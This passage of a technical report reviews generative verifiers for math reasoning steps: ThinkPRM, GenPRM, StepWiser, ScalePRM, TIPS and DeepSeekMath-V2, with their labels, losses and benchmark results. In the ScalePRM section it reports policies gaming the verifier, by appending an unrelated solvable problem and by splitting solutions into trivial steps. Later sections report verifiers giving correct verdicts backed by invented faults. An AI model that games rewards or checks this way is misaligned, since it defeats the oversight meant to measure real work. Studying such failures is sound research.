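Another sample might be careless: "The step subtracts the discount from the full price, which is the right operation. The step is correct." The score would then be perhaps 0.96. Because the score depends on which critique the verifier happens to write, both teams also average over K critiques:

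$$r_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_\phi(\text{yes} \mid x_t, v^{(k)})$$

If seven of eight critiques find the error and give the step a score of 0.02, and one misses it and gives 0.96, the average is 0.14. This is below a cut-off of 0.5, so the verifier flags the step. With only one of these critiques, picked at random, it would miss the error one time in eight.

Averaging the scores of several critiques amounts to voting, because most scores are close to 0 or 1. Voting helps only in cases the verifier usually judges correctly. If each critique independently has an 80% chance of reaching the right verdict, more than half of eight critiques will be right 94% of the time. If the chance is 40%, this falls to 17%, which is worse than using a single critique. Real critiques also share the verifier's systematic errors, so they are less independent than this calculation assumes.

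A verifier is generative in this sense only if it writes a critique before its verdict, so one that writes only "yes" or "no" does not qualify. *ScalePRM* includes a version that gives a verdict on each step with no rationale, and Zhao and colleagues train a similar model for comparison.

### How ThinkPRM learns from 1,000 critiques

Khalifa and colleagues started with QwQ-32B-Preview and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters), all of which already reason at length. Prompting these models to act as judges worked poorly, so they fine-tuned the models on critiques written by QwQ-32B-Preview.

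The problems and solutions came from PRM800K. For each solution prefix, QwQ wrote four critiques, giving every step a short analysis and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". A program kept a critique only if it followed the format, had at most 4,096 tokens and agreed with the human label on every step. The team stopped at 1,000 critiques, split about evenly between solutions with right and wrong answers.

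These critiques cover about 8,100 step labels, roughly 1% of the 712,000 in the training set. The number of labels used is somewhat higher, because the program also needed labels to reject critiques that disagreed with them. Unlike a classifier trained only on the labels, ThinkPRM also learns from a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning.

The filter checks only the verdicts, not the reasoning behind them. A critique of step 3 claiming "36 − 9 = 26, so 25 is wrong" would pass. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some spurious critiques may remain.

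The fine-tuning loss is the usual one for language models. For a critique of M tokens on a solution with steps s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>T</sub>, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p_\theta(v_i \mid q, s_1, \ldots, s_T, v_1, \ldots, v_{i-1})$$

The average critique has 1,037 tokens and eight verdicts, so verdicts make up less than 1% of the tokens the model trains on. The rest train it to write the analysis, whereas a classifier trains only on the verdicts. Fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter model took an hour and a half on one GPU.

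ThinkPRM computes one score for the whole prefix. Given the first three lines of the pens solution, it writes verdicts of "correct", "correct" and "incorrect". A program then appends the question "Is the solution correct?" and divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.02 and "no" has 0.95, the score is about 0.021.

### What ThinkPRM improved

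The table compares each model before and after fine-tuning on the two hardest parts of *ProcessBench*. The last two columns give the share of unusable outputs on OlympiadBench, such as endless loops or missing verdicts.

| Base model | OlympiadBench, judge | OlympiadBench, ThinkPRM | Omni-MATH, judge | Omni-MATH, ThinkPRM | Unusable, judge | Unusable, ThinkPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 76.3 | 5.4 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 1.4 |
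| R1-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 73.4 | 45.7 | 74.0 | 18.2 | 1.1 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 87.3 | 67.8 | 85.7 | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 73.1 | 55.5 | 73.2 | 7.9 | 15.1 |

These F1 scores cannot be compared with the others in this report. Khalifa and colleagues report that random guessing scores 39.1% and 32.7%, which is far too high for a test that requires the exact position of the error. Those figures fit a test of only whether each solution is correct, scored by standard F1 with correct solutions as the positive class.

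Some of the gain comes from teaching the models to finish their outputs. More than half of the smallest model's outputs were unusable before training. The choice of prompt also matters. With a prompt to look for the first wrong step, the 14-billion-parameter judge scored 77.7% on OlympiadBench and 76.6% on Omni-MATH without any training. That reduces ThinkPRM's lead from 14.5 points to 9.6 on OlympiadBench and from 17.9 to 9.1 on Omni-MATH.

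The comparison with a classifier is more informative, because both start from the same base model. Khalifa and colleagues trained classifiers on all of PRM800K, and ThinkPRM beat them by up to 8 points on *ProcessBench*. In best-of-N on 100 MATH problems, the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM matched or beat its classifier at every number of solutions. In beam search on the same problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter version beat its classifier by about 5 points, and averaging four critiques added more than 5 more points.

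ThinkPRM also beat the classifier outside mathematics, although its training data contained only mathematics. It led by 8 points on physics questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 4.5 points on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. But the physics test has only 86 questions, so the 8-point lead is about seven questions. Khalifa and colleagues give the same leads in the abstract of the 2026 journal version.

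The classifier may also have been at a disadvantage because the team used its score at the last step, and that score is often an extrapolation when the solution is faulty.

The team also tried filtering critiques only by whether the last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer. This kept 128,000 critiques, compared with 65,000 when every step's verdict had to match the human label, but the verifier trained on the larger set did substantially worse in beam search. Human step labels therefore still matter, even if the verifier needs few of them. Training on all 65,000 critiques from the stricter filter, instead of 1,000, improved best-of-N on MATH but reduced accuracy outside mathematics.

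### Relative progress estimation

GenPRM doesn't use human labels. Zhao and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of the 7,500 MATH training problems, stopping once they had both correct and incorrect ones. A stronger mathematics model then continued the solutions from each step, 32 times per step on easy problems, 64 on medium ones and 128 on hard ones.

To turn the counts into labels, the team introduced *relative progress estimation*. It divides the success rate after a step by the success rate before it, and labels the step as correct if the ratio reaches a threshold ε:

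$$P_t = \frac{\text{MC}(x_t)}{\text{MC}(x_{t-1})}, \qquad y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P_t \geq \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here MC is the soft Monte Carlo label. If it falls to zero at some step, the method also sets it to zero for all later steps. The table shows this calculation for the pens solution, with ε = 0.8 as in the main experiments.

| Step | Before | After | Ratio | Label | Hard label |
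|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 3 = 36 | 6/8 | 7/8 | 1.17 | 1 | 1 |
| The discount is 9 | 7/8 | 8/8 | 1.14 | 1 | 1 |
| 36 − 9 = 25 | 8/8 | 1/8 | 0.13 | 0 | 1 |
| The answer is 25 | 1/8 | 0/8 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the hard rule, the ratio catches the wrong subtraction, because the success rate fell by seven eighths. It also handles hard problems better than a fixed cut-off on the success rate, because a correct step that leaves the rate unchanged at 0.1 has a ratio of 1.

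The method resembles an advantage in reinforcement learning, and Zhao and colleagues say that a good step should be both correct and beneficial. But a threshold of 0.8 accepts any step that preserves at least 80% of the success rate, even one that makes no progress because it only restates the question. When the team raised the threshold to ε = 1 to require progress, the *ProcessBench* score fell to 72.3%, below the 73.2% for hard labels.

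Sampling noise probably explains much of this. Suppose the true success rate is 0.5 both before and after a correct step, and the completer writes 64 continuations from each point. The measured ratio falls below 1 about 46% of the time, but below 0.8 only about 11% of the time.

The first step's starting success rate comes from the model that wrote the solutions, while the later rates come from the mathematics model. If the mathematics model succeeds more often, the first step's ratio is too high and could hide an error.

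### Critiques with executed code

QwQ-32B then critiqued each step by writing an analysis in words and then a short program to check it. For step 3 of the pens solution, the program might be one line that prints 36 − 9. The training pipeline ran the code and appended the output, here 27, to the text before QwQ continued. If the output contradicted the analysis, QwQ usually generated more reasoning until the two agreed.

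At the end, QwQ gave the position of the first wrong step, or −1 if it found none. As in Qwen's consensus filtering, Zhao and colleagues discarded any solution whose verdict did not match the labels from relative progress estimation. This removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 training examples. The set is small, but each example required dozens of continuations per step and a critique from a 32-billion-parameter model.

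GenPRM fine-tunes three R1-distilled models with the same kind of loss as ThinkPRM. To judge a new solution, each model works through the steps in order. It can use its earlier critiques and code outputs when judging a step, and the step's score is the probability the model assigns to "yes" after the code has run.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
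| Verdicts without critiques, 7B | 63.9 | 65.8 | 54.5 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| GenPRM-7B, one critique | 78.7 | 80.3 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| GenPRM-7B, eight critiques | 81.0 | 85.7 | 78.4 | 76.8 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-32B, one critique | 83.1 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| GenPRM-32B, eight critiques | 85.1 | 86.3 | 78.9 | 80.1 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

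These are standard *ProcessBench* scores. With eight critiques, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM beats the 72-billion-parameter Qwen classifier. Zhao and colleagues also report this result in the abstract of the 2026 conference version. Voting adds 7.0 points on Omni-MATH but only 2.3 on GSM8K, where GenPRM still trails both Qwen classifiers.

A critique can also help a policy revise its work. Zhao and colleagues had a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model revise its answers using GenPRM's critiques. The Gemma model's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 66.9% to 74.0%, then to 76.9% after two more rounds.

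### What the ablations credit

The first row of the table comes from a model trained on the same 23,000 examples with the critiques removed. GenPRM with one critique scores 15.2 points higher. This gap overstates GenPRM's advantage over classifiers, because a classifier trained on more data can close much of it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a classifier trained on about 344,000 samples, scores only 1.7 points below GenPRM with one critique.

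The team trained and tested GenPRM with different parts of its critiques to separate the effects of analysis and code. The scores below use eight critiques, except the first row, which uses none.

| Training data | Written before the verdict | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | nothing | 60.0 |
| Code only | code, not executed | 64.2 |
| Code only | code, executed | 69.6 |
| Analysis only | analysis | 78.8 |
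| Both | analysis | 79.3 |
| Both | analysis and code, not executed | 79.9 |
| Both | analysis and code, executed | 80.5 |

The written analysis accounts for nearly all the improvement. Running the code adds 5.4 points when the verifier writes only code, but 0.6 when it also writes an analysis. Code that computes 36 − 9 adds little when the analysis already gives 27, and many mistakes in competition mathematics are not calculation errors.

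Relative progress estimation makes a smaller difference, raising the score from 73.2% to 75.2% with one critique and from 78.5% to 80.5% with eight. Subtracting the success rates instead of dividing them gives up to 74.3% and 80.2%, so using a ratio matters little. The team compared the thresholds on *ProcessBench*, which may overstate the best one's score. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 both gave 73.5% with one critique, hardly better than hard labels. On OlympiadBench, hard labels did better than the chosen threshold, by 1.0 point with one critique and 2.2 with eight.

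### How critiques go wrong

The most visible failure is a critique that never ends. Khalifa and colleagues found that correct critiques from the untrained 14-billion-parameter model usually had fewer than 3,000 tokens, while many of the wrong ones had 7,000 to 8,000, close to the limit. In one example, the verifier found a faulty step in a solution about an infinite continued fraction. That should have been enough to reject the solution, but the verifier then tried to solve the problem itself. Its algebra correctly gave √2, but a flawed numerical check gave about 2.414, and it kept restarting the derivation to resolve the conflict.

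Fine-tuning mostly removed this behaviour from the three distilled models, whose critiques were then 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. It didn't work for QwQ, whose share of unusable outputs on OlympiadBench rose from 7.9% to 15.1%. The team trained only a small set of added weights in QwQ and thinks full training would probably help.

A verdict can also contradict the analysis before it. When the untrained 14-billion-parameter model checked a geometry solution, it wrote that a symmetry claim had no proper justification and that the 45-degree angles were unconvincing. It then wrote that the solution probably reached the right answer and gave the verdict "yes", with reservations. The doubts were sound, but a program that reads only the verdict would miss them.

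False alarms can spread from one step to the next. When critiquing step 2 of the pens solution, a model might read "the discount" as the discount on one pen, calculate $0.75 and mark the 9 as wrong. Khalifa and colleagues observed that once ThinkPRM has marked a step as incorrect, it becomes more likely to mark later ones as incorrect too, which they call *step label interference*. GenPRM also reads its earlier critiques, so it may have the same problem.

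Even when the verdicts are right, the scores are often too extreme. Once a critique ends in "so it is incorrect", the model assigns almost all its probability to that verdict, however weak the argument was. This makes it hard to rank two solutions with scores of 0.98 and 0.99. Averaging the scores from several critiques gives intermediate values, but Khalifa and colleagues found that eight critiques were barely better than four in best-of-N.

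They also had ThinkPRM reconsider a single critique by appending phrases such as "Let's verify again". On 200 Omni-MATH cases from *ProcessBench*, ThinkPRM improved with longer thinking, while the prompted judge got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. For the same number of tokens, sampling separate critiques worked about as well as reconsidering one, or slightly better. Both teams used only supervised fine-tuning, and Zhao and colleagues name reinforcement learning as a next step.

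### Critiques against more solutions

In the best-of-N tests of ThinkPRM, every verifier chose from the same number of solutions. This leaves out the cost of the critiques, which can be longer than the solutions themselves. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, included it. They used the same model to write solutions and critiques, so the cost of S solutions with V critiques each is proportional to

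$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

where λ is the length of a critique relative to a solution. With λ = 2, checking 16 solutions four times each costs as much as writing 144 solutions. The question is whether those 144 solutions would do better with a simple majority vote.

At moderate computing budgets, voting did better than the verifier. On 128 MATH problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the verifier needed eight times as much computation to match voting and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. With QwQ-32B on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the verifier needed four times as much to match voting and 16 times as much for a gain of 2.5%.

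But voting stops improving after about 128 solutions, and it can't choose a right answer that appears less often than a wrong one. On the hardest MATH problems, the verifier's success rate was up to 30% higher than voting's in relative terms. For a compute budget C large enough to justify critiques, Singhi and colleagues estimate that the best number of solutions grows as C<sup>0.57</sup> and the best number of critiques per solution as C<sup>0.39</sup>. With ten times the budget, the best split has about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

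The other competitor is a classifier that needs little compute. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier that gives each complete solution one score, in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 solutions gave 60.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 66.6% for voting. Weighting each vote by the classifier's score gave 68.8%, and a rule that combines average scores with a penalty for rare answers gave 69.1%.

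Scoring the 32 solutions with the classifier added 2% to the computation needed to write them. Having Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter generative verifier, critique each solution once would have taken about 76 times as much computation as the classifier. On a single GPU, writing the solutions took 24 minutes, scoring them with the classifier took less than two seconds, and generating two critiques of each took 57 minutes.

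Montgomery and colleagues report that, for the same budget, the classifier with voting was up to 15.3% more accurate than Heimdall. That lead was at a limit of 13.8 minutes. By the paper's timings, Heimdall could write and check only about one solution in that time, so it had nothing to choose from, while the classifier had time for 16. At 15.7 minutes, enough for Heimdall to check four solutions, the lead was 2.8%, and beyond 22.5 minutes it disappeared. The result is therefore better evidence that critiques are a poor use of a very small budget than that classifiers judge better.

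There are good objections to both comparisons. A better verifier can reach the same accuracy with less computation, and in the Llama experiments a fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less than a prompted one. Both studies also tested verifiers that judge whole solutions. Generating more solutions doesn't help find the wrong line in a given one, so for that task critique models should be compared with step classifiers such as Qwen's. The limited evidence on training favours critiques when labels are scarce. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that generative models make better use of small training sets, and recommends step classifiers where solutions are short and the step labels are clean.

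Khalifa and colleagues argue that the gains justify the extra computation. In their results, ThinkPRM's advantage over the classifier came mainly from the harder problems in both MATH and the physics set, so a system could reserve critiques for those and use a classifier or a plain vote for the rest.

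## Training generative verifiers by reinforcement learning

GenPRM and ThinkPRM learn by imitating a larger model's critiques, with a loss that depends far more on the wording than on the verdict. Suppose the larger model's critique of step 3 of the pens solution has 39 tokens of analysis followed by the verdict "incorrect". A verifier that gives each analysis token a probability of 0.9 and the verdict 0.1 has a loss of 6.41, while one that gives each analysis token 0.8 and the verdict 0.9 has a loss of 8.81. The first verifier has the lower loss, although it would usually get the verdict wrong.

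A correct critique, such as "25 + 9 is 34, not 36", gets no credit under this loss if its wording differs from the teacher's. The verifier is also trained only to continue the teacher's text, but at test time it has to continue its own, including any mistakes.

In reinforcement learning, the verifier generates its own critiques, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. With GRPO, the verifier generates several critiques of the same step, and each critique's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If three of four critiques find the error in step 3, each of the three gets +0.25 and the fourth gets −0.75. The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes every token of the successful critiques more likely, however they are worded.

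### StepWiser's steps and labels

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, trained a generative step verifier by reinforcement learning. Splitting solutions at line breaks often separates an equation from the sentence that introduces it, so they first taught the policy to mark its own step boundaries. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model divided correct solutions into chunks that each had a single purpose, such as setting up an equation, and the team fine-tuned the policy on these divided solutions. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy then wrote 6.8 chunks per solution instead of 9.9 steps, and its accuracy on MATH stayed at 73.3%.

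The chunks also made better training data for reinforcement learning. With hard labels, they raised a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier's *ProcessBench* score from 32.4% to 36.1%, but they made almost no difference for a classifier.

To label a chunk, the team sampled 16 continuations from its end and tried three rules. The first is the ordinary hard rule. The second is GenPRM's ratio of success rates, with a threshold of 0.7 or 0.8 depending on the model. The third uses the combined score of Setlur and colleagues, with a best-of-4 prover, and labels the chunk as good if the score is above zero. At step 3 of the pens solution, the success rate falls from 8/8 to 1/8 and the prover's value falls from 1 to 0.41. With α = 0.8, the combined score is 0.125 − 0.8 × 0.59, or about −0.34, so this rule marks the step as wrong, as the ratio does. Labelling the data for the larger model took about 14 days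 on eight A100 GPUs.

The verifier reads the problem, the earlier chunks and the new chunk, writes an analysis and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". One problem in early training was that the labels were unbalanced. With the smaller policy, the hard rule labelled 70.2% of chunks as good, so a verifier that always answered "Positive" would have earned an average reward of 0.70. The team removed examples from the larger class until the two classes were the same size.

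The other problem was that the verifier became overconfident. When all four critiques of a chunk give the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the verifier learns nothing from them. If each critique is right 95% of the time, this happens for 81% of groups. Training stalled after about 200 updates until the team relaxed GRPO's limit on how much an update may raise a token's probability.

### What reinforcement learning added

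The table gives *ProcessBench* scores for versions of the verifier trained on labels from the ratio rule.

| Verifier | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, supervised | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Critiques, imitation | 23.1 | – |
| Verdict only, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Critiques, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |
| The same, without balancing the labels | – | 47.9 |

In the small model, reinforcement learning accounts for nearly all of the gain, and writing a critique adds only 1.9 points. In the larger model, the critique adds 12.6 points, about as much as reinforcement learning adds without a critique. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's better reasoning, which a verifier can use only by writing it out.

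The imitation result is limited evidence because it covers only the small model, which imitated critiques selected from a static set by rejection sampling rather than those of a much stronger teacher. GenPRM-7B, which imitated a 32-billion-parameter model, scored 75.2% with one critique, compared with 61.9% for the best StepWiser model. The two started from different base models, so this comparison isn't conclusive either.

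Fresh critiques may also help less as verifiers get larger. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained verifiers to pick the one correct program out of two to five. Learning from the verifier's own current output mattered most for small models. At 14 billion parameters, preference training (DPO) without fresh sampling came close to the full method at 5.2 times lower cost. These verifiers judge whole programs, so the result may not carry over to verifiers that judge individual steps.

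Xiong and colleagues say that the two labelling rules based on changes in success are consistently better than hard labels. The results for the 7-billion-parameter verifier support this, with 61.9% for the combined score, 60.5% for the ratio and 53.8% for hard labels. For the small verifier, the ratio (36.2%) was about level with hard labels (36.1%), and the combined score was lower (34.8%).

The better verifier also helped the policy somewhat. When the 7-billion-parameter policy rewrote each chunk the verifier rejected, up to five times, its accuracy on MATH rose from 73.3% to 79.0%. With a classifier trained on the same labels, it rose to 76.7%.

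### ScalePRM and labels without reference answers

StepWiser's labels require a known answer to every problem. *ScalePRM* does without these answers by having the judge do more computation. Qwen3-32B analyses each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decides whether each step is correct. *ScalePRM* then randomly picks one analysis that agrees with the vote on every step and uses it as a training example. The verifiers are fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 63,000 such examples, so they still learn by imitation. Reinforcement learning is used only afterwards, to train a policy with rewards from the finished verifier.

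The team trained verifiers with three output formats. The first verifier writes only a verdict on whether the final answer is right. The second writes a verdict for each step before this final verdict, and the third also writes a reason before each step verdict. *ProcessBench* can't test the first format because that format doesn't identify a step. The table gives the scores for the other two.

| Source of the training data | Step verdicts | Step verdicts with reasons |
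|---|---|---|
| One analysis | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Analysis with the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 16 analyses, vote on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| 16 analyses, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Voting on each step did slightly better than giving the judge the reference answer. The team thinks this is because a judge shown the answer approves flawed steps in solutions that reach it and rejects sound steps in solutions that don't. In a check of 788 steps, the voted labels agreed with the team's own annotations 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single analysis. Quality also depends partly on the judge's size. Voting on each step with a 14-billion-parameter judge gave 65.1%.

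Surprisingly, writing reasons lowered the score, even though critiques added 15 points in GenPRM. This may be because GenPRM started from models already trained to reason at length, and this verifier didn't. It may also be because adding reasons makes the imitation loss depend mostly on wording instead of almost entirely on verdicts.

The order reversed when the verifiers were used to reward a policy. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward based only on the verifier's final "yes" or "no" and a format check. The policy averaged 41.1% on MATH and two years of AIME problems with the verifier that wrote reasons, 34.0% with the one that gave only step verdicts, and 33.5% with the one that gave only an answer verdict. Rewarding the policy by checking its answers against known ones gave 38%. In the paper's main comparison, on six benchmarks, the two step formats scored closer together, at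 47.4% and 44.1%.

*ScalePRM* attributes the advantage to the richer feedback that reasons provide, but the policy never receives the reasons, so they can help only by making the final verdict more accurate or harder to fool. Without strict format rules, policies learned to fool the verifier by appending an unrelated problem that they could solve, and the verifier gave the whole text full marks.

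Rewarding the share of correct steps also encouraged the policy to split steps into trivial ones. In one version, this share made up 40% of the reward. The pens solution has two correct steps out of four, which would earn 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Splitting its first step into six trivial ones makes seven out of nine correct and earns 0.31, even though the answer is still wrong. As the policy learned to do this, one solution grew from 19 steps to 39.

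### TIPS and the reward for the outcome verdict

Xiong and colleagues argue that step labels are a much better training signal than final outcomes, citing StepWiser's score of 61.9% against 43.9% for RL-TANGO, an earlier verifier of similar size trained by reinforcement learning on outcomes alone. Fan and colleagues later reported evidence against this view. Their method, TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), also rewards only the verdict on the outcome, yet their verifiers became much better at finding wrong steps.

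The verifier reads a complete solution, reasons about it, and then writes a label of 1 or 0 for every step and one for the final answer. The reward is 1 if the final label is right, whatever the step labels are, but the resulting advantage applies to every token, including the step labels. On the pens solution, if the verifier notices that 36 − 9 = 27, it will probably label the steps 1, 1, 0, 0 and the answer 0, and get the reward. If it misses the error, it will probably write 1 throughout and get no reward.

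A critique that rejects "12 × 3 = 36" and every step after it also earns the reward here. But a verifier that regularly does this would reject correct solutions that begin the same way and lose the reward on those. LCA relies on error-free solutions for the same kind of correction.

Fan and colleagues support the idea with a bound from information theory. Let Z be the written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome and R what the network has computed before it writes anything. If the verifier gets the outcome wrong with probability P<sub>e</sub>, then

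$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information that the reasoning contains about the step labels. The right side is the uncertainty about the outcome before the verifier writes, minus both the entropy of the verifier's error rate and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if all step labels were known. If both outcomes seem equally likely before the verifier writes (1 bit), the error rate is 10% (0.47 bits) and the step labels leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the step labels.

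The method should work if the outcome is hard to guess without reasoning, training reduces the outcome errors, and the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome. The paper adds that the base model must already be able to check a solution step by step.

However, a verifier could satisfy the bound without finding the error. It could solve the problem itself, get $27 and compare the answers, without examining any of the steps. The outcome is either right or wrong, so the right side of the bound is at most one bit, while choosing among the five possible first-error labels of the pens solution can take 2.3 bits.

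The case for TIPS therefore rests on its experiments, which used 3,200 solutions to MATH training problems. The table compares problem solving on the 2026 AIME with error finding. The second row shows a control model that the team trained to solve problems instead of judging solutions.

| Model | AIME 2026 | *ProcessBench* F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53.3 | 63.8 |
| Trained to solve problems | 55.8 | 62.8 |
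| Trained with TIPS | 53.3 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.0 | 60.3 |
| Trained with TIPS | 80.8 | 85.2 |

The improvement therefore did not come from better problem solving. The trained verifier scored 85.2%, compared with 78.3% for Qwen's 72-billion-parameter classifier, roughly 79% for GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus as prompted judges, and 87.9% for o1-mini. Some of the 25-point gain may come from learning to finish in the required format, as with ThinkPRM. In best-of-8 selection, the same training raised accuracy only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

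Training raised the instruct model's *ProcessBench* score by 13.9 points when the model wrote out its reasoning, but by only 0.7 points when it wrote labels alone. StepWiser's verdict-only verifiers still gained 10 to 12 points from reinforcement learning, but their reward came from step labels.

TIPS also failed with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model quickly became better at judging outcomes, but its step judgements improved only briefly and then got worse. Fan and colleagues think it learned a shortcut for telling whether a solution was wrong. A version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved at both. RL-TANGO also started from a Qwen2.5 7-billion-parameter model, so its low score may be partly due to the base model rather than the lack of step labels.

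The gains were smaller for agents that use tools, which may fail a task by omitting an action. Average accuracy at finding the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points, though one model's accuracy fell on one of the four test sets.

### Right verdicts with invented faults

Rewarding a verifier for its verdict doesn't ensure that its explanation is correct. Two annotators with doctoral-level training examined 60 TIPS critiques of *ProcessBench* solutions. The verifier located the first error correctly in 47 cases, but its explanation was wrong in nine of those. The risk is greater when the verdict covers a whole solution, because a verifier that invents a fault in an incorrect solution still reaches the right verdict.

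Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, where the verifier grades whole proofs rather than steps. It describes a proof's faults, then gives a score of 1 if the proof is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, or 0 if it is fatally flawed. The basic reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s is an expert's. A verifier can therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof while describing errors that don't exist, as long as its score matches the expert's.

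Their remedy is a second verifier that reads the problem, the proof and the critique, and checks whether the claimed faults are real and justify the score. Experts graded a set of critiques to train it. The first verifier's reward is then a product:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Here R<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the output has the required form, and R<sub>meta</sub> is the second verifier's grade for the critique. The table shows how the grading rules apply to a proof whose true score is 0.

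| Critique | R<sub>score</sub> | R<sub>meta</sub> | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a real fatal error, scores 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names a real and an invented error, scores 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Names only invented errors, scores 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds no error, scores 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the second verifier gives full marks to a critique that missed every error, because it is instructed to check only the errors that the critique claims. Checking a claimed error is easier than finding one, but it means that the score reward alone penalizes missed errors, and only when they change the score. If a proof contains two fatal errors, a critique that names only the later one can still earn the full reward. That is acceptable for grading a proof, but a PRM has to find the first error.

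With the product reward, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. But the quality grades come from the second verifier, which also supplied the reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to write critiques that get high grades without being better. Grades from experts would be stronger evidence that the critiques improved.

Shao and colleagues also used the second verifier to label new proofs. The first verifier analyses a proof many times, and the second checks every analysis that reports a fault. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If the second verifier confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are left out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report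 that the labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks.

Developers of judges that compare two responses have also begun to reward the content of critiques. *EnGRICH* (2026) derives criteria from human critiques and uses them to reward parts of a new critique. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) supervises both the judge's verdict on each criterion and its final preference. A step verifier could use a similar reward for naming the right error, but it would need labels that describe the error as well as mark its position.

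## AdaptiveStep and the question of where a step ends

The division into steps is part of what defines a PRM, though most of the systems described so far take it as given. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a PRM as a function that cuts a solution into pieces and gives each piece a reward, which makes an ORM a PRM with a single step. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a step classifier's training loss applies only at the step boundaries.

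### The pens solution in two blocks

Suppose the policy had written the pens solution as two paragraphs, "12 × 3 = 36. The discount is 9." and "36 − 9 = 25. The answer is 25." The labels would be different even though the text is the same.

| | Four lines | Two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, up to the first error | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Hard Monte Carlo labels | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Continuations, at eight per step | 32 | 16 |
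| Scores in the final verdict | 4 | 2 |

When the solution is split into four lines, the hard rule marks the wrong subtraction as correct because one continuation repairs it. When it is split into two blocks, no continuation starts right after the subtraction, so the automatic labels match the human ones with half the computation, but the second block's label doesn't show which of its two lines is wrong. The number of steps also affects the solution's overall score when the step scores are multiplied, since a product of four scores tends to be lower than a product of two.

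A finer division that cuts between "36 − 9 =" and "25" would narrow the error down to one number, but it would require eight more continuations and a label for a fragment that isn't yet a complete claim.

### The usual rules and how they fail

*PDCR* (2026) lists three ways to divide a solution into steps: training the policy to write markers, using the policy's confidence, and applying simple rules to the text, which it calls the most common method. The simplest rule is to cut at line breaks, but *ProcessBench* found that policies use them inconsistently. Zheng and colleagues warn that a PRM may penalize a valid partial step because the cut fell in an awkward place. In long reasoning, according to *Beyond the First Error* (2025), cutting at double line breaks separates connected ideas and produces so many steps that labelling becomes more expensive. During reinforcement learning, a policy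 that is exploring may also format its text irregularly, so *InfoDensity* (2026) uses 50-token chunks in training instead of double line breaks.

Markers such as "Step 1:" clearly separate steps only as long as the policy keeps writing them. *ExpRL* (2026) used "###" headings as boundaries. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model normally wrote several headings per response, but after training with process rewards and a length penalty, many of its responses had one or none. The number of headings varied much more in a related model trained without the penalty, so *ExpRL* attributes the loss mainly to the combination of process rewards and the penalty. A PRM that depends on these markers effectively becomes an ORM when they disappear.

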